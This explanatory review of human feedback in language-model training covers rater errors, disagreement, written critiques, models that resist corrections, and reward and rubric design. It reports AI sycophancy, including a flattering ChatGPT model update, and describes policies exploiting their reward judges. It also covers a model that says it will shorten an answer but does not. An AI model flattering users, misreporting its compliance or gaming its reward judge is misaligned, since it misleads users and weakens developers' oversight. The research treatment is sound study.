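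The researchers tested the effect of tone more directly by instructing models to write in either an assertive or a hesitant style. Crowdworkers didn't see these instructions. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers often missed factual errors, and missed more when the writing was assertive. By the researchers' count, hesitant responses contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter, but crowdworkers thought they contained more.

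The researchers knew the hypothesis when they made their checks, so those checks are not a perfect standard. The experiment still suggests that giving raters separate criteria is not enough if they don't check each one. A rater who reads a confident explanation of why the shirt cost £48 can tick "factually correct" as easily as "helpful". Hosking and colleagues suggest more precise instructions, several examples and training as partial remedies, but did not test them.

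Helping raters check claims may do more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of relabelling a set of human-verified preferences. A language model guided by human judgements matched the verified labels more often than people working without AI assistance. The gap was largest on objective tasks, where a model with tools can verify claims. This supports giving raters fact-checking tools, although the comparison changed the whole labelling process, not just the tools.

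### When disagreement is not a mistake

Better checking would not settle most disagreements about preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that raters favoured opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where every preference was slight. They sorted samples of these disagreements by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. Disagreement about length contributed to 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors that some raters had missed or judged less serious contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

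About a fifth of the disagreements between raters came from prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, one user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response said it was a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Raters cannot learn from training which response the user wanted.

Majority voting hides disagreement among raters. When Zhang and his co-authors trained a reward model on majority labels, it predicted that its preferred response would win 79% of the time on pairs where raters agreed, and still 66% of the time on pairs that most raters had called a tie.

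Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined whether some labels reflect any preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, they looked in two public datasets for cases where the same person had judged the same or similar material more than once. One rater had scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to nearly the same request in different words. For prompts that meant the same thing, 17% of scores differed by more than 30 points.

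Ghafouri and his co-authors connect this with decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. But some of the instability may have arisen because the dataset with the greetings showed replies from several models side by side, so a score could depend on the alternatives. The researchers also found that inconsistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than consistent ones, and that removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which might explain part of the difference in scores.

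Consistency checks also miss raters who reliably apply different meanings. To one person "helpful" means informative, to another emotionally supportive, and to a third practical, and each could repeat their own judgements perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if raters disagree because they understood the question differently, the developer should fix the question before building models for people with different values.

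### The rater's beliefs and wish for approval

Suppose a user writes, "I think the shirt originally cost £48. Is that right?" One response congratulates her and the other explains that it cost £50. A rater who has made the same mistake will choose the congratulation in good faith. A rater who knows the answer but finds the correction rude might also choose it. If the user is the rater, her judgement includes how it feels to be told she is wrong.

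A model trained on such choices can become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear even when it is false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 15,000 human comparisons from a public dataset. They used GPT-4 to label how the responses differed, then measured which differences predicted the human choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. The crowdworkers who made these choices had also written the user's side of the conversation, so the beliefs were often their own.

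The effect was small. No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. But the bias always points the same way, so it doesn't cancel out over thousands of pairs as careless mistakes tend to. If agreeing with the user raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, a reward model that fits the data will score agreeable responses about 0.24 higher. The policy can then raise its score by agreeing whenever a user expresses an opinion.

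In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed poor decisions. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to favourable results from tests with users. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings-based reward, so how much that reward contributed is uncertain.

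In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments, 1,604 participants read or discussed advice about interpersonal conflicts. Those who received sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the advice as higher in quality. Their ratings would have been a poor guide to which advice a model should be trained to give.

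Third-party raters don't get the user's pleasure of being flattered, but they can still share the user's false beliefs. A rater who also thinks the shirt cost £48 will reward the same wrong answer, so raters also need a way to check the answers.

### Rewriting a vague instruction

"Choose the more helpful response" leaves each rater to decide what helpful means. A more task-focused version might read:

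> Decide which response better does what the person asked. First, briefly note what the request asks for. Check each response separately before comparing them, using a search engine or calculator where it helps, and mark false statements and anything the response leaves undone. Then choose the response whose faults matter less to the request, or the clearer one if their faults matter equally. Give no credit for length, a confident tone, or agreement with the person's opinion or your own. Record how much better your choice is, and copy the words that decided it. If you can't choose, record "no real difference", "the request has more than one reasonable meaning", or "I could not check the answer". For example, suppose someone asks what a shirt cost before a 20% discount if it now costs £40. Response A explains confidently and at length that it cost £48. Response B says only "£50". B is much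 better because A gets wrong the one thing the person wanted to know.

Raters could learn from this example that short answers win, so the full instructions should include another in which the longer response is correct.

The evidence for these changes varies:

| Change | Evidence from education or surveys | Evidence from raters of models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit criteria | Reviews find that rubrics make marking more reliable | High agreement on safety labels, but no comparison group |
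| Anchor examples | Reliability is higher when rubrics come with examples or training | No direct test in these studies |
| Tools for checking facts | Not tested in the marking studies above | Some direct evidence from *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Warning about tone and agreement | Halo effects are well documented | Experiments show the biases, but not that a warning reduces them |
| Options to record uncertainty | "Don't know" options change survey answers substantially | Studies show why raters disagree, but did not test these options |
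| Copying the deciding words | Not tested in the marking studies above | No direct test in these studies |

Raters who freely use the options for uncertainty will produce fewer usable comparisons, because comparative judgement usually doesn't allow ties and developers often discard them before training a reward model. But each option calls for a different response. A prompt with two meanings could become an example of when the model should ask for clarification, while an answer that the rater could not check should go to someone with more expertise. If raters were forced to choose, both cases would reach the reward model as ordinary preferences.

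A developer could test the whole instruction by randomly giving half of the raters the vague version and the other half the detailed version. The test pairs should include responses with planted errors, some written confidently and some agreeing with a mistake in the prompt. The better version leads more raters to reject those responses, even if raters agree less on matters of taste.

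## The format of written critiques and whether models use them

A rater who picks the £50 answer over the £48 one could also write down what was wrong with the £48 answer. This critique can give much more information than the choice alone, but it only helps if the student or model uses it.

### Where students lose a comment

Daumiller and Meyer divide a student's handling of feedback into four stages, with action as a separate step afterwards. The student who answered £48 has to notice the note in her exercise book, read it, work out what it means, and accept it before she redoes the problem. Poor reading can stop her at the second stage, and shaky knowledge of percentages can stop her at the third. She may also accept the note and still be unable to act on it.

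*Feedback complexities interact with prior knowledge* (Töllner, Kuhl and Besser, 2026) cites research in which a considerable number of students read their feedback but did nothing with it. Possible explanations in the paper are that the feedback contains more than the student can process, is unclear, comes too late, or offers no help with improving.

Students who do use feedback benefit unequally. Meyer and colleagues leave the reasons to future research, but prior knowledge is probably one of them. Töllner and colleagues had 190 German seventh-graders add fractions on tablets. One group got no feedback, and another got only right-or-wrong verdicts. Two more groups got verdicts and, after each mistake, an explanation of either the procedure or the idea behind it. Only the groups given explanations did significantly better than the group without feedback, though they did not do significantly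 better than the group given only verdicts. Explaining the idea also weakened the link between students' prior knowledge and their performance, so it seems to have helped weaker students most. Each group had at most 50 students, too few to detect small differences between types of feedback.

### Length, praise and trust

Advice on the format of comments is easier to find than experiments that test it. Reviewers broadly agree that a comment should be clear and short enough to take in, and that the student should be able to act on it. "Be more careful with percentages" is clear and short, but it gives the student nothing specific to do.

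Teachers often soften criticism with praise. Parkes, Abercrombie and McCarty (2013) tested the "feedback sandwich", which puts criticism between two layers of praise, on medical students learning to write patient notes. The students believed that the sandwich improved their later work, but the researchers found no evidence of this. Meyer and colleagues add that researchers have sometimes linked combining praise with criticism to lower effort and performance. Criticism alone is not clearly safer. Meyer and colleagues also describe a study in which negative feedback lowered students' belief in their own ability and made them feel threatened, and the students did not use it.

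Students judge feedback partly by its source. In *AI or Human?* (2024), Nazaretsky and colleagues found that university students rated feedback from an AI lower once they knew an AI had written it, although the words had not changed.

Students' opinions of feedback are a doubtful guide to what works. Töllner and colleagues cite studies in which the quality of the message best predicted whether students used it. But participants in a symposium described by Meyer and colleagues said that ratings of quality may reflect the provider's credibility, and that there is little evidence that such perceptions predict learning. They recommended recording what students do with a comment instead of asking students about it. The same caution applies when developers ask people which of two critiques they prefer.

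### Human critiques as training data

An early attempt to train a model on written comments comes from Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They had a version of GPT-3 summarise posts from the website Reddit, and asked experienced annotators to describe the single most important shortcoming of each summary in whatever words they liked. It could be a missing point, a factual mistake or muddled writing. Training then took three steps:

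1. The model read the post, its summary and the comment, and wrote five new summaries.
2. A model judged which of the five best incorporated the comment.
3. The researchers trained GPT-3 to produce the chosen summary from the post alone.

The last step aims to improve the model's first attempt. Song and colleagues later found that first attempts hardly improve when developers only reward a model for good revisions. With up to 5,000 examples, the method worked at least as well as training on summaries the annotators had written. The researchers then added a reward model, trained on comparisons, to pick the best of 64 summaries. People preferred the result to a human-written summary about 50.8% of the time, effectively a tie. Using comments and comparisons together worked better than using either alone.

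The second step was the weak one. The judge's choice beat a randomly chosen revision 56% of the time, whereas the longest revision won 65% of the time. Longer summaries may have covered more of the post, or the people comparing them may have preferred longer ones.

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered critiques on a much larger scale, as part of the project that produced the HelpSteer3-Preference comparisons. They recruited over 7,000 annotators, who wrote 2 to 10 sentences on how helpful a response was. Every critique had to begin with a fixed phrase such as "The response is partially helpful". Annotators saw two responses to each prompt and could revise both critiques before submitting them, which discouraged harsh words about minor faults. As with the comparisons, the researchers kept only the three critiques of each response that agreed most. A different group then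 edited the responses to match the critiques, skipping responses that most annotators had called perfect or not helpful at all.

The data cover 81,642 responses with critiques and 14,461 with edits. An average critique has 438 characters, or roughly 70 words.

People paid to apply feedback can ignore it too. Early in the project, editors often changed whatever they disliked, usually by cutting text, and the researchers had some tasks redone. The researchers also had each editor summarise the changes, used a language model to check which critiques the summary covered, and dropped the critiques it didn't cover.

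The model that learned from these edits had a different fault, often returning the original response unchanged. Good edits preserve most of the wording, so a model that copies everything still predicts most of the tokens correctly. To counter this, Wang and colleagues added 3,274 examples that each paired a good edit with a bad one, and half of the bad edits were plain copies of the original response.

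In the finished system, one model drafts an answer, a second criticises it and a third edits it. The system, built on Llama models with 70 billion weights, scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts. This was a leading result in March 2025, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 92.3 and OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4, but part of it came from generating many drafts and edits, not from the critiques alone.

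Developers can also give the critiques to the reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert model stands in for the human. The researchers put its comments on a few outputs into the reward model's prompt, as a rubric or as examples, and train the policy on the resulting scores. When the expert model's own rating of the policy drops significantly, they collect new comments and rewrite the prompt.

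### Critiques that help raters find faults

Models can also write critiques for raters. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws, and the critiques also exposed flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described them as a reviewer would, so the researchers knew which bugs a critic should find. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the trained critic's comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist and flagged trivial problems. People who worked with it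 caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Invented errors become a bigger problem as models get better. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain an error. A critic that spots 90 of them, but also invents an error in a fifth of the sound answers, raises 180 false alarms, or two for every real error it catches. If only 10 answers contain an error, the same critic raises about 22 false alarms for every real error it catches. A rater who checks every criticism will then spend most of their time on false alarms, and one who stops checking will mark good answers wrong.

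Newer critic models still have these problems. *GoodPoint* (2026), a study of machine-written comments on scientific papers, found that models without special training, especially small ones, produced bland, general feedback. Their comments also included invented problems and, more often than human reviewers' comments, requests for material already in the paper. Training on authors' responses to reviews made the comments more specific and better ordered by importance.

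Critics may also look for the wrong kind of fault. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from six models with feedback from teachers on university essays. In one example, a student listed the television shows and music she enjoyed with another person. The teacher asked how the details served one central idea, and who the essay was for. Two models commented on repetitive sentences, and a third asked for more detail. None of the six models, which are fairly old by now, changed its focus between drafts and between students as the teachers did.

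How a system presents its help also affects whether raters think for themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. For the shirt problem, "20% off £48 leaves £38.40" is therefore probably a better aid than "This answer is wrong", because the rater can check it in seconds.

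### Models that keep their first answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models adopt good feedback. A solver model attempted a problem, and if its answer was wrong, a feedback model that had the correct answer (and the full solution, where one existed) explained the mistake without giving the answer away. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and the tasks ranged from trivia to competition mathematics.

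Explanations helped more than verdicts. After ten rounds on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, Llama-4-Maverick had solved 73.3% of the problems with explanations, 26.7 percentage points more than with verdicts alone. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is eight.

Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Every solver then levelled off below the accuracy that a model would reach if it used all the feedback. The best models fell 15 to 25 points short on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

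GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that tried each in turn would be right by the fourth attempt without any explanation. Yet after ten rounds of verdicts, Llama-4-Maverick had answered only about 86% correctly. The solvers often went back to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

The researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to label the cause of failure for each problem that Claude never solved, and people who checked a sample agreed with 96% of its labels. Depending on the task, resistance to clear and accurate feedback accounted for 63% to 100% of the failures, and poor feedback for most of the rest. However, the "resistance" label can also cover a lack of ability. No solver scored above 20% on an artificial multiplication task with unfamiliar rules, and a model that cannot do the arithmetic will fail even if it tries to follow the feedback.

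### Whether newer models still resist

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models on hard problems in mathematics, programming and logic. GPT-5 gained more from feedback than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but all the models left many problems unsolved after several rounds. In one exchange, Gemini 2.5 Flash considered the teacher's correction, decided to "stick with my answer", and repeated that answer word for word.

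They then trained that model with reinforcement learning on conversations with a teacher, rewarding it when it eventually reached the right answer. The training used only mathematics, but the model also became better at using feedback on other tasks. Its score on a set of language puzzles rose from 42% to 56%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts left it at about 42%. Developers can therefore use training to fix poor uptake of feedback, at least partly.

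Later models do even better on one narrow kind of task. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the *Feedback Friction* one, gave 19 models writing tasks that a program could check, such as producing a text of an exact length. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. The table shows the percentage of tasks that selected models completed, including any they got right on the first draft.

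| Model | Exact length | Required words and positions | Sentence rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1 | 54.8 | 97.1 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 43.2 |

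The best two models almost never fail, but size and age don't explain how the others rank. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, beat several much newer ones. Better starting drafts don't fully explain its success, because when it and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, all written by Qwen, Llama succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%.

Counting words is very different from fixing an argument, so these scores don't prove that the best models now use every kind of critique. The evidence on broader tasks comes from slightly older models. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026), GPT-5 solved 19.3% of tasks in a business programming language at the first attempt and 77.1% after five rounds of error messages. Extra attempts alone would have raised the success rate somewhat. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* separates the effect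 of feedback from that of extra attempts by having models revise with and without the user's comment. On natural conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. A small model fixed it in 53% and 26% of cases, respectively.

A model that accepts every correction will also accept wrong ones. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that training on critiques can teach a model to follow them indiscriminately, and Klissarov and colleagues raise the same worry about their own method. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5-mini was hardly ever stubborn, but in one scenario it readily gave up its answers under pressure and then did no better than chance.

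Poor critiques can be worse than no explanation. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) reports that GPT-5 reached 82.8% on a hard mathematics test when told only whether its answers were right, but 74.5% when the weaker GPT-5 mini commented on them. On an easier test, where GPT-5 mini was a competent critic, its comments worked slightly better than right-or-wrong verdicts. Tests of whether models use critiques should therefore include false ones, such as telling a model that correctly answered £50 that it should have added 20% to £40.

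### Whether models and students fail for the same reasons

Unlike a student, who may never read a comment, a model always processes the comments in its prompt. The nearest equivalent to an unread comment is a long conversation in which earlier drafts influence the model more than the latest correction does. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, between 79% and 90% of failed attempts, depending on the task, repeated an earlier draft exactly. The researchers took cases where a model was repeating earlier drafts and deleted everything except the task, the current draft and the feedback on it. Llama 3.1 8B then produced a new draft on its next try 42 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22%. With some other models, deleting the history made repetition more common. The history clearly influences revisions, but it can't be the main reason they fail.

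Students and models can both misinterpret feedback. Klissarov and colleagues show that when one leading model was told to "be concise" after a long answer, it replied that it would be concise in future but didn't shorten the answer.

Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found that people were, unexpectedly, more likely to correct mistakes they had been sure of, perhaps because the surprise of being wrong made them pay attention. By contrast, *Feedback Friction* found no clear relation in models between confidence in the first answer and success after feedback, but it measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens, which may miss whatever corresponds to certainty. The paper also ruled out two other simple explanations for models' resistance to feedback. Models were no more resistant on well-known subjects or on problems that needed more steps, and different models got stuck on different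 questions.

Some failures occur at the last step, when the model tries to act on the feedback. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too many words when asked to shorten a text and to add too few when asked to lengthen it. A student who agrees that £40 is 80% of the price but can't work out 100% has much the same problem. Nothing in these experiments corresponds to a student who rejects a comment because it threatens her self-image or she distrusts the teacher.

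### A critique of the £48 answer

Suppose the student or model wrote, "20% of £40 is £8, so the original price was £48." A full critique might read:

> The question asks what the shirt cost before the discount, so taking 20% off your answer should leave £40. You correctly made the original price higher than £40. The mistake is in "20% of £40", because the shop took 20% off the original price, not the sale price. £40 is therefore 80% of the original price. You can use this to find the full price, then check that taking 20% off it gives £40.

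The first sentence of the critique states the goal as a test that the answer must pass, following Hattie and Timperley's question "Where am I going?" The case for stating the goal to students is mostly theoretical, and none of these experiments on models isolates the effect of doing so.

The second sentence of the critique identifies what was right, as information about the work rather than praise for the person. The case for including it is stronger for models than for students. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) lists three common failures in revision: the model spoils something that was correct, ignores the comment, or fixes the error and makes a new one further on. Naming the correct part may prevent the first of these, although no experiment covered here tests that sentence by itself.

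Reviews of classroom research recommend identifying the mistake and explaining it. *Feedback Friction* suggests the same for models, which improved more with explanations than with verdicts. But those explanations included guidance as well as the location of the error, so the gain may not come from locating the error.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) compared specific, actionable comments with generic ones when a model revised its own work. The model scored 43.2 with specific comments and 31.2 with generic ones when rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, but the gap was smaller when making code faster (27.5 against 26.0). The critique of the shirt answer suggests a next step without saying "divide £40 by 0.8", which would not help with a different discount.

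The critique has 75 words, which suits a student and is close to the average in HelpSteer3. A model could process a critique ten times as long, so accuracy matters more than brevity when the reader is a model.

Quoting the mistake shows a student or a rater exactly where to look, but in self-distillation it could reinforce the mistake, as Kara and Ersoy found. A critique for self-distillation should therefore start with the correct step instead. Here it would begin, "The shop took 20% off the original price, so £40 is 80% of it", and continue to £50 in the model's own style, which would leave a student little to work out.

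Critiques in HelpSteer3 open with a fixed form of sentence, such as "The response is partially helpful", which lets developers find the critiques that agree and discard the outliers. At the top of a student's page, the same sentence would be a grade, which could distract her from the comment, as grades distracted many of Butler's pupils.

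## Turning human judgements into a reward

Most training methods need a number, even when raters give written feedback. Reinforcement learning treats that number as a reward to accumulate, so more is always better, but raters may mean something else by it.

### What people mean by a reward

Suppose an owner wants to teach a dog to walk up a path and into the house. She praises each step forward (0.5) and mildly scolds each step back (−0.25). If the dog takes the praise as a message about which steps are right, it will soon walk straight in. But if it wants as much praise as possible, it should stay on the path, because every step back and forward again earns a net 0.25, while going indoors ends the exercise.

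Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people create such loops. They showed 39 people single steps by 24 virtual dogs and asked for feedback on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). The dogs were supposed to reach a house without entering the garden. Feedback from 36 of the 39 people contained at least one loop that would reward a dog for circling repeatedly. One loop ran up the path, through the forbidden garden and back to the start, and its total reward averaged 1.20.

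People who judge isolated steps might not notice the loops, so the researchers also had participants train programs that responded to their feedback. Some programs tried to infer what the teacher wanted, and others maximised reward. People managed to teach the whole task to the programs that tried to infer the teacher's intent. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path but often did not enter the house, and people did not reduce their praise in response. Programs that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to train. The results were much the same when the learner was a virtual child. A simulated teacher that saved its large reward for reaching the house succeeded with every kind of program, which shows that the task was teachable.

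These were short sessions with cartoon learners, and experienced trainers might do better. But people also seem to treat punishment as a message. *Punishment* reports that people expect a punishment that communicates but imposes no loss to work as well as one that imposes a loss.

A rater who gives one score to a finished response cannot create a loop like this, because the model has nothing to go back to. The danger arises when developers reward separate steps or turns. Suppose they count a user's thanks as reward, and users thank the model whenever it corrects itself. The model could then get more reward by answering £48 to the shirt problem and correcting itself than by answering £50 straight away. Even a single score can reward something the rater didn't intend. A rater who gives a high score for clear working means that this amount of working was good, but the model may score higher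 still by showing more.

### Praise for improvement

People also judge an action by what they expect from the learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told people that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at the task they were about to teach it. The dog's behaviour matched that description for two rounds. In the third round, the dog took the same safe but roundabout route whatever people had been told, and they rated its first step from −50 to 50.

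| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The step received praise when it was an improvement and criticism when it was not. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but both differed clearly from the first.

MacGlashan and his co-authors argue that this kind of feedback resembles the advantage, the number that GRPO and SDPO also use to decide what to reinforce. Its general definition is

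A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of taking action a in situation s is Q − V, where Q is the value of that action and V is the average value of what the learner currently does in that situation. Suppose an answer of £48 has a value of 0, the right method with a slip in the arithmetic has a value of 0.6, and an answer of £50 has a value of 1. While the learner nearly always answers £48, V is about 0 and the slip has an advantage of about +0.6. Once the learner nearly always answers £50, V is about 1 and the same slip has an advantage of about −0.4. The advantage of answering £50 falls from about 1 to about 0, much as teachers stop praising what a student has mastered.

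This is a sensible way to teach, but it distorts a reward model built for ratings on one fixed standard. Suppose that in January, when the policy mostly answers £48, a rater gives that wrong answer four out of five because it is an improvement. In June, when the policy mostly answers £50, the rater gives the correct £50 three out of five because it is nothing special. A reward model fitted to both ratings will score the wrong answer above the right one.

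MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure in a robot that used TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats feedback as examples of a fixed reward. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects present, it stayed still, as intended. But when they rewarded it once for this, the robot moved forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier total and so lowered the estimated value of staying still.

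Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, so any praise for staying makes staying more likely. They used it to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. One of the researchers did all the training, so this is more a demonstration than a fair test of the two algorithms. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can settle on poor behaviour even when the feedback is an advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges.

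**What the instructions must fix.** Comparisons give some protection against drift. A rater who sees the slip and the plain £50 side by side will prefer £50 in either month, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between scores. Ratings of single responses and thumbs-up buttons lack this protection. Comparisons can still drift if raters start to care more about style once most answers are right.

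Developers don't need raters to reward improvement, because GRPO already subtracts the average score of the policy's current responses. Raters should therefore apply the same standard throughout. In the instructions, developers can define each score, tell raters to ignore how good the model usually is, and specify whether to judge partial progress or only the result. It would also help to hide which version of the model wrote each response and to mix in some old responses, as examination boards do with pre-marked scripts. None of the experiments above tested these instructions. Raters who see unrelated responses from many models may also have weaker expectations than people who have just watched one dog fail twice.

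### Several criteria, one number

A fixed standard usually has more than one part. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity, and response B scores 0.6 and 0.9. The usual way to combine each response's scores is a weighted average.

| Weights (accuracy, clarity) | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The order of the two responses changes when the weight on accuracy passes 0.625, and nothing in the responses shows whether the weight should be above or below that value. Any choice of weights is a judgement about what matters, even if the developer never discusses it.

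An average also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a perfectly clear answer that is completely wrong would score 0.5. If that is unacceptable, the developer can require a minimum accuracy score before counting the other scores. With a minimum of 0.8, A would win whatever the weights.

A criterion's assigned weight may differ from its actual influence on training, because GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt. If every response scores 0.9 for accuracy, accuracy has no effect on the update even with a weight of 0.7, and only differences in clarity matter.

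### Rubrics and checklists as rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics, or lists of criteria, to train a policy on medical and science questions. A language model wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, usually working from a reference answer. One rubric, for a question about treating a patient whose blood was too acidic, required the formula for the full dose and a recommendation to give only part of it at first. GPT-4o-mini then judged the policy's answers, either by checking each item, with the results combined in a weighted average, or by reading the whole rubric and giving one score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall, although it doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria.

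The table shows results on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians.

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
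| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Adding a rubric raised scores by 8 points without a reference answer and by about 4 with one. Rubrics written for specific questions worked better than a fixed list of general criteria. But GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and testing, so the policy may partly have learned to produce answers that this model scores highly. Rubrics beat using the judge's overall score as the reward by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by up to 7% on GPQA, where the questions are multiple-choice and the choice of judge hardly matters.

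The weights mattered less than the example of A and B suggests. Removing the labels that marked items as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Weights decide the result when criteria conflict, but a good answer often meets most of a long list at once. Removing the "pitfall" items, which name mistakes to avoid, made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

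*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a checklist method for everyday requests. The researchers had small models answer each request and a larger model list how the answers failed. They turned these failures into yes-or-no questions, each rated for importance from 0 to 100. A judge model scored every response 25 times on each question, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a text contains three commas, they included the program's result. They then used the scores to pair responses, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them with DPO.

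The model trained with checklists improved on all five benchmarks, whereas conventional reward models raised scores on some and lowered them on others. The most informative comparison used the same judge but had it give only overall scores. On InFoBench, which tests requests with several requirements, the model scored 78.1% before training, 84.1% after training with checklists, and 76.1% after training with overall scores. The paper's title still overstates the result, since one reward model did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation.

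Rubrics can also complement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports work in which combining automatic checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones gave better results than using either alone.

### Reward models that write before they score

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner et al., 2024) trains a reward model to critique a response and then use the critique to score it. The model first learned to imitate critiques from a larger model. It then wrote its own, which were used to train its scores to match human preferences. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models choose the better of two responses, accuracy rose by about 5 points for a model with 8 billion weights and 6 points for one with 70 billion.

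Writing a critique lets the reward model work something out, such as whether 20% off £48 leaves £40, before it gives a score. Developers can also sample several critiques of one response and combine the scores. DeepSeek did this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), where a 27-billion-parameter reward model using 32 samples roughly matched a model about 25 times as large.

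A score that is more accurate on a fixed set of responses may still become unreliable in training, because the policy keeps producing new responses that suit the judge. In the 2026 experiments below, policies exploited the judges even though the judges also had to explain each decision.

### When the score rises and the work gets worse

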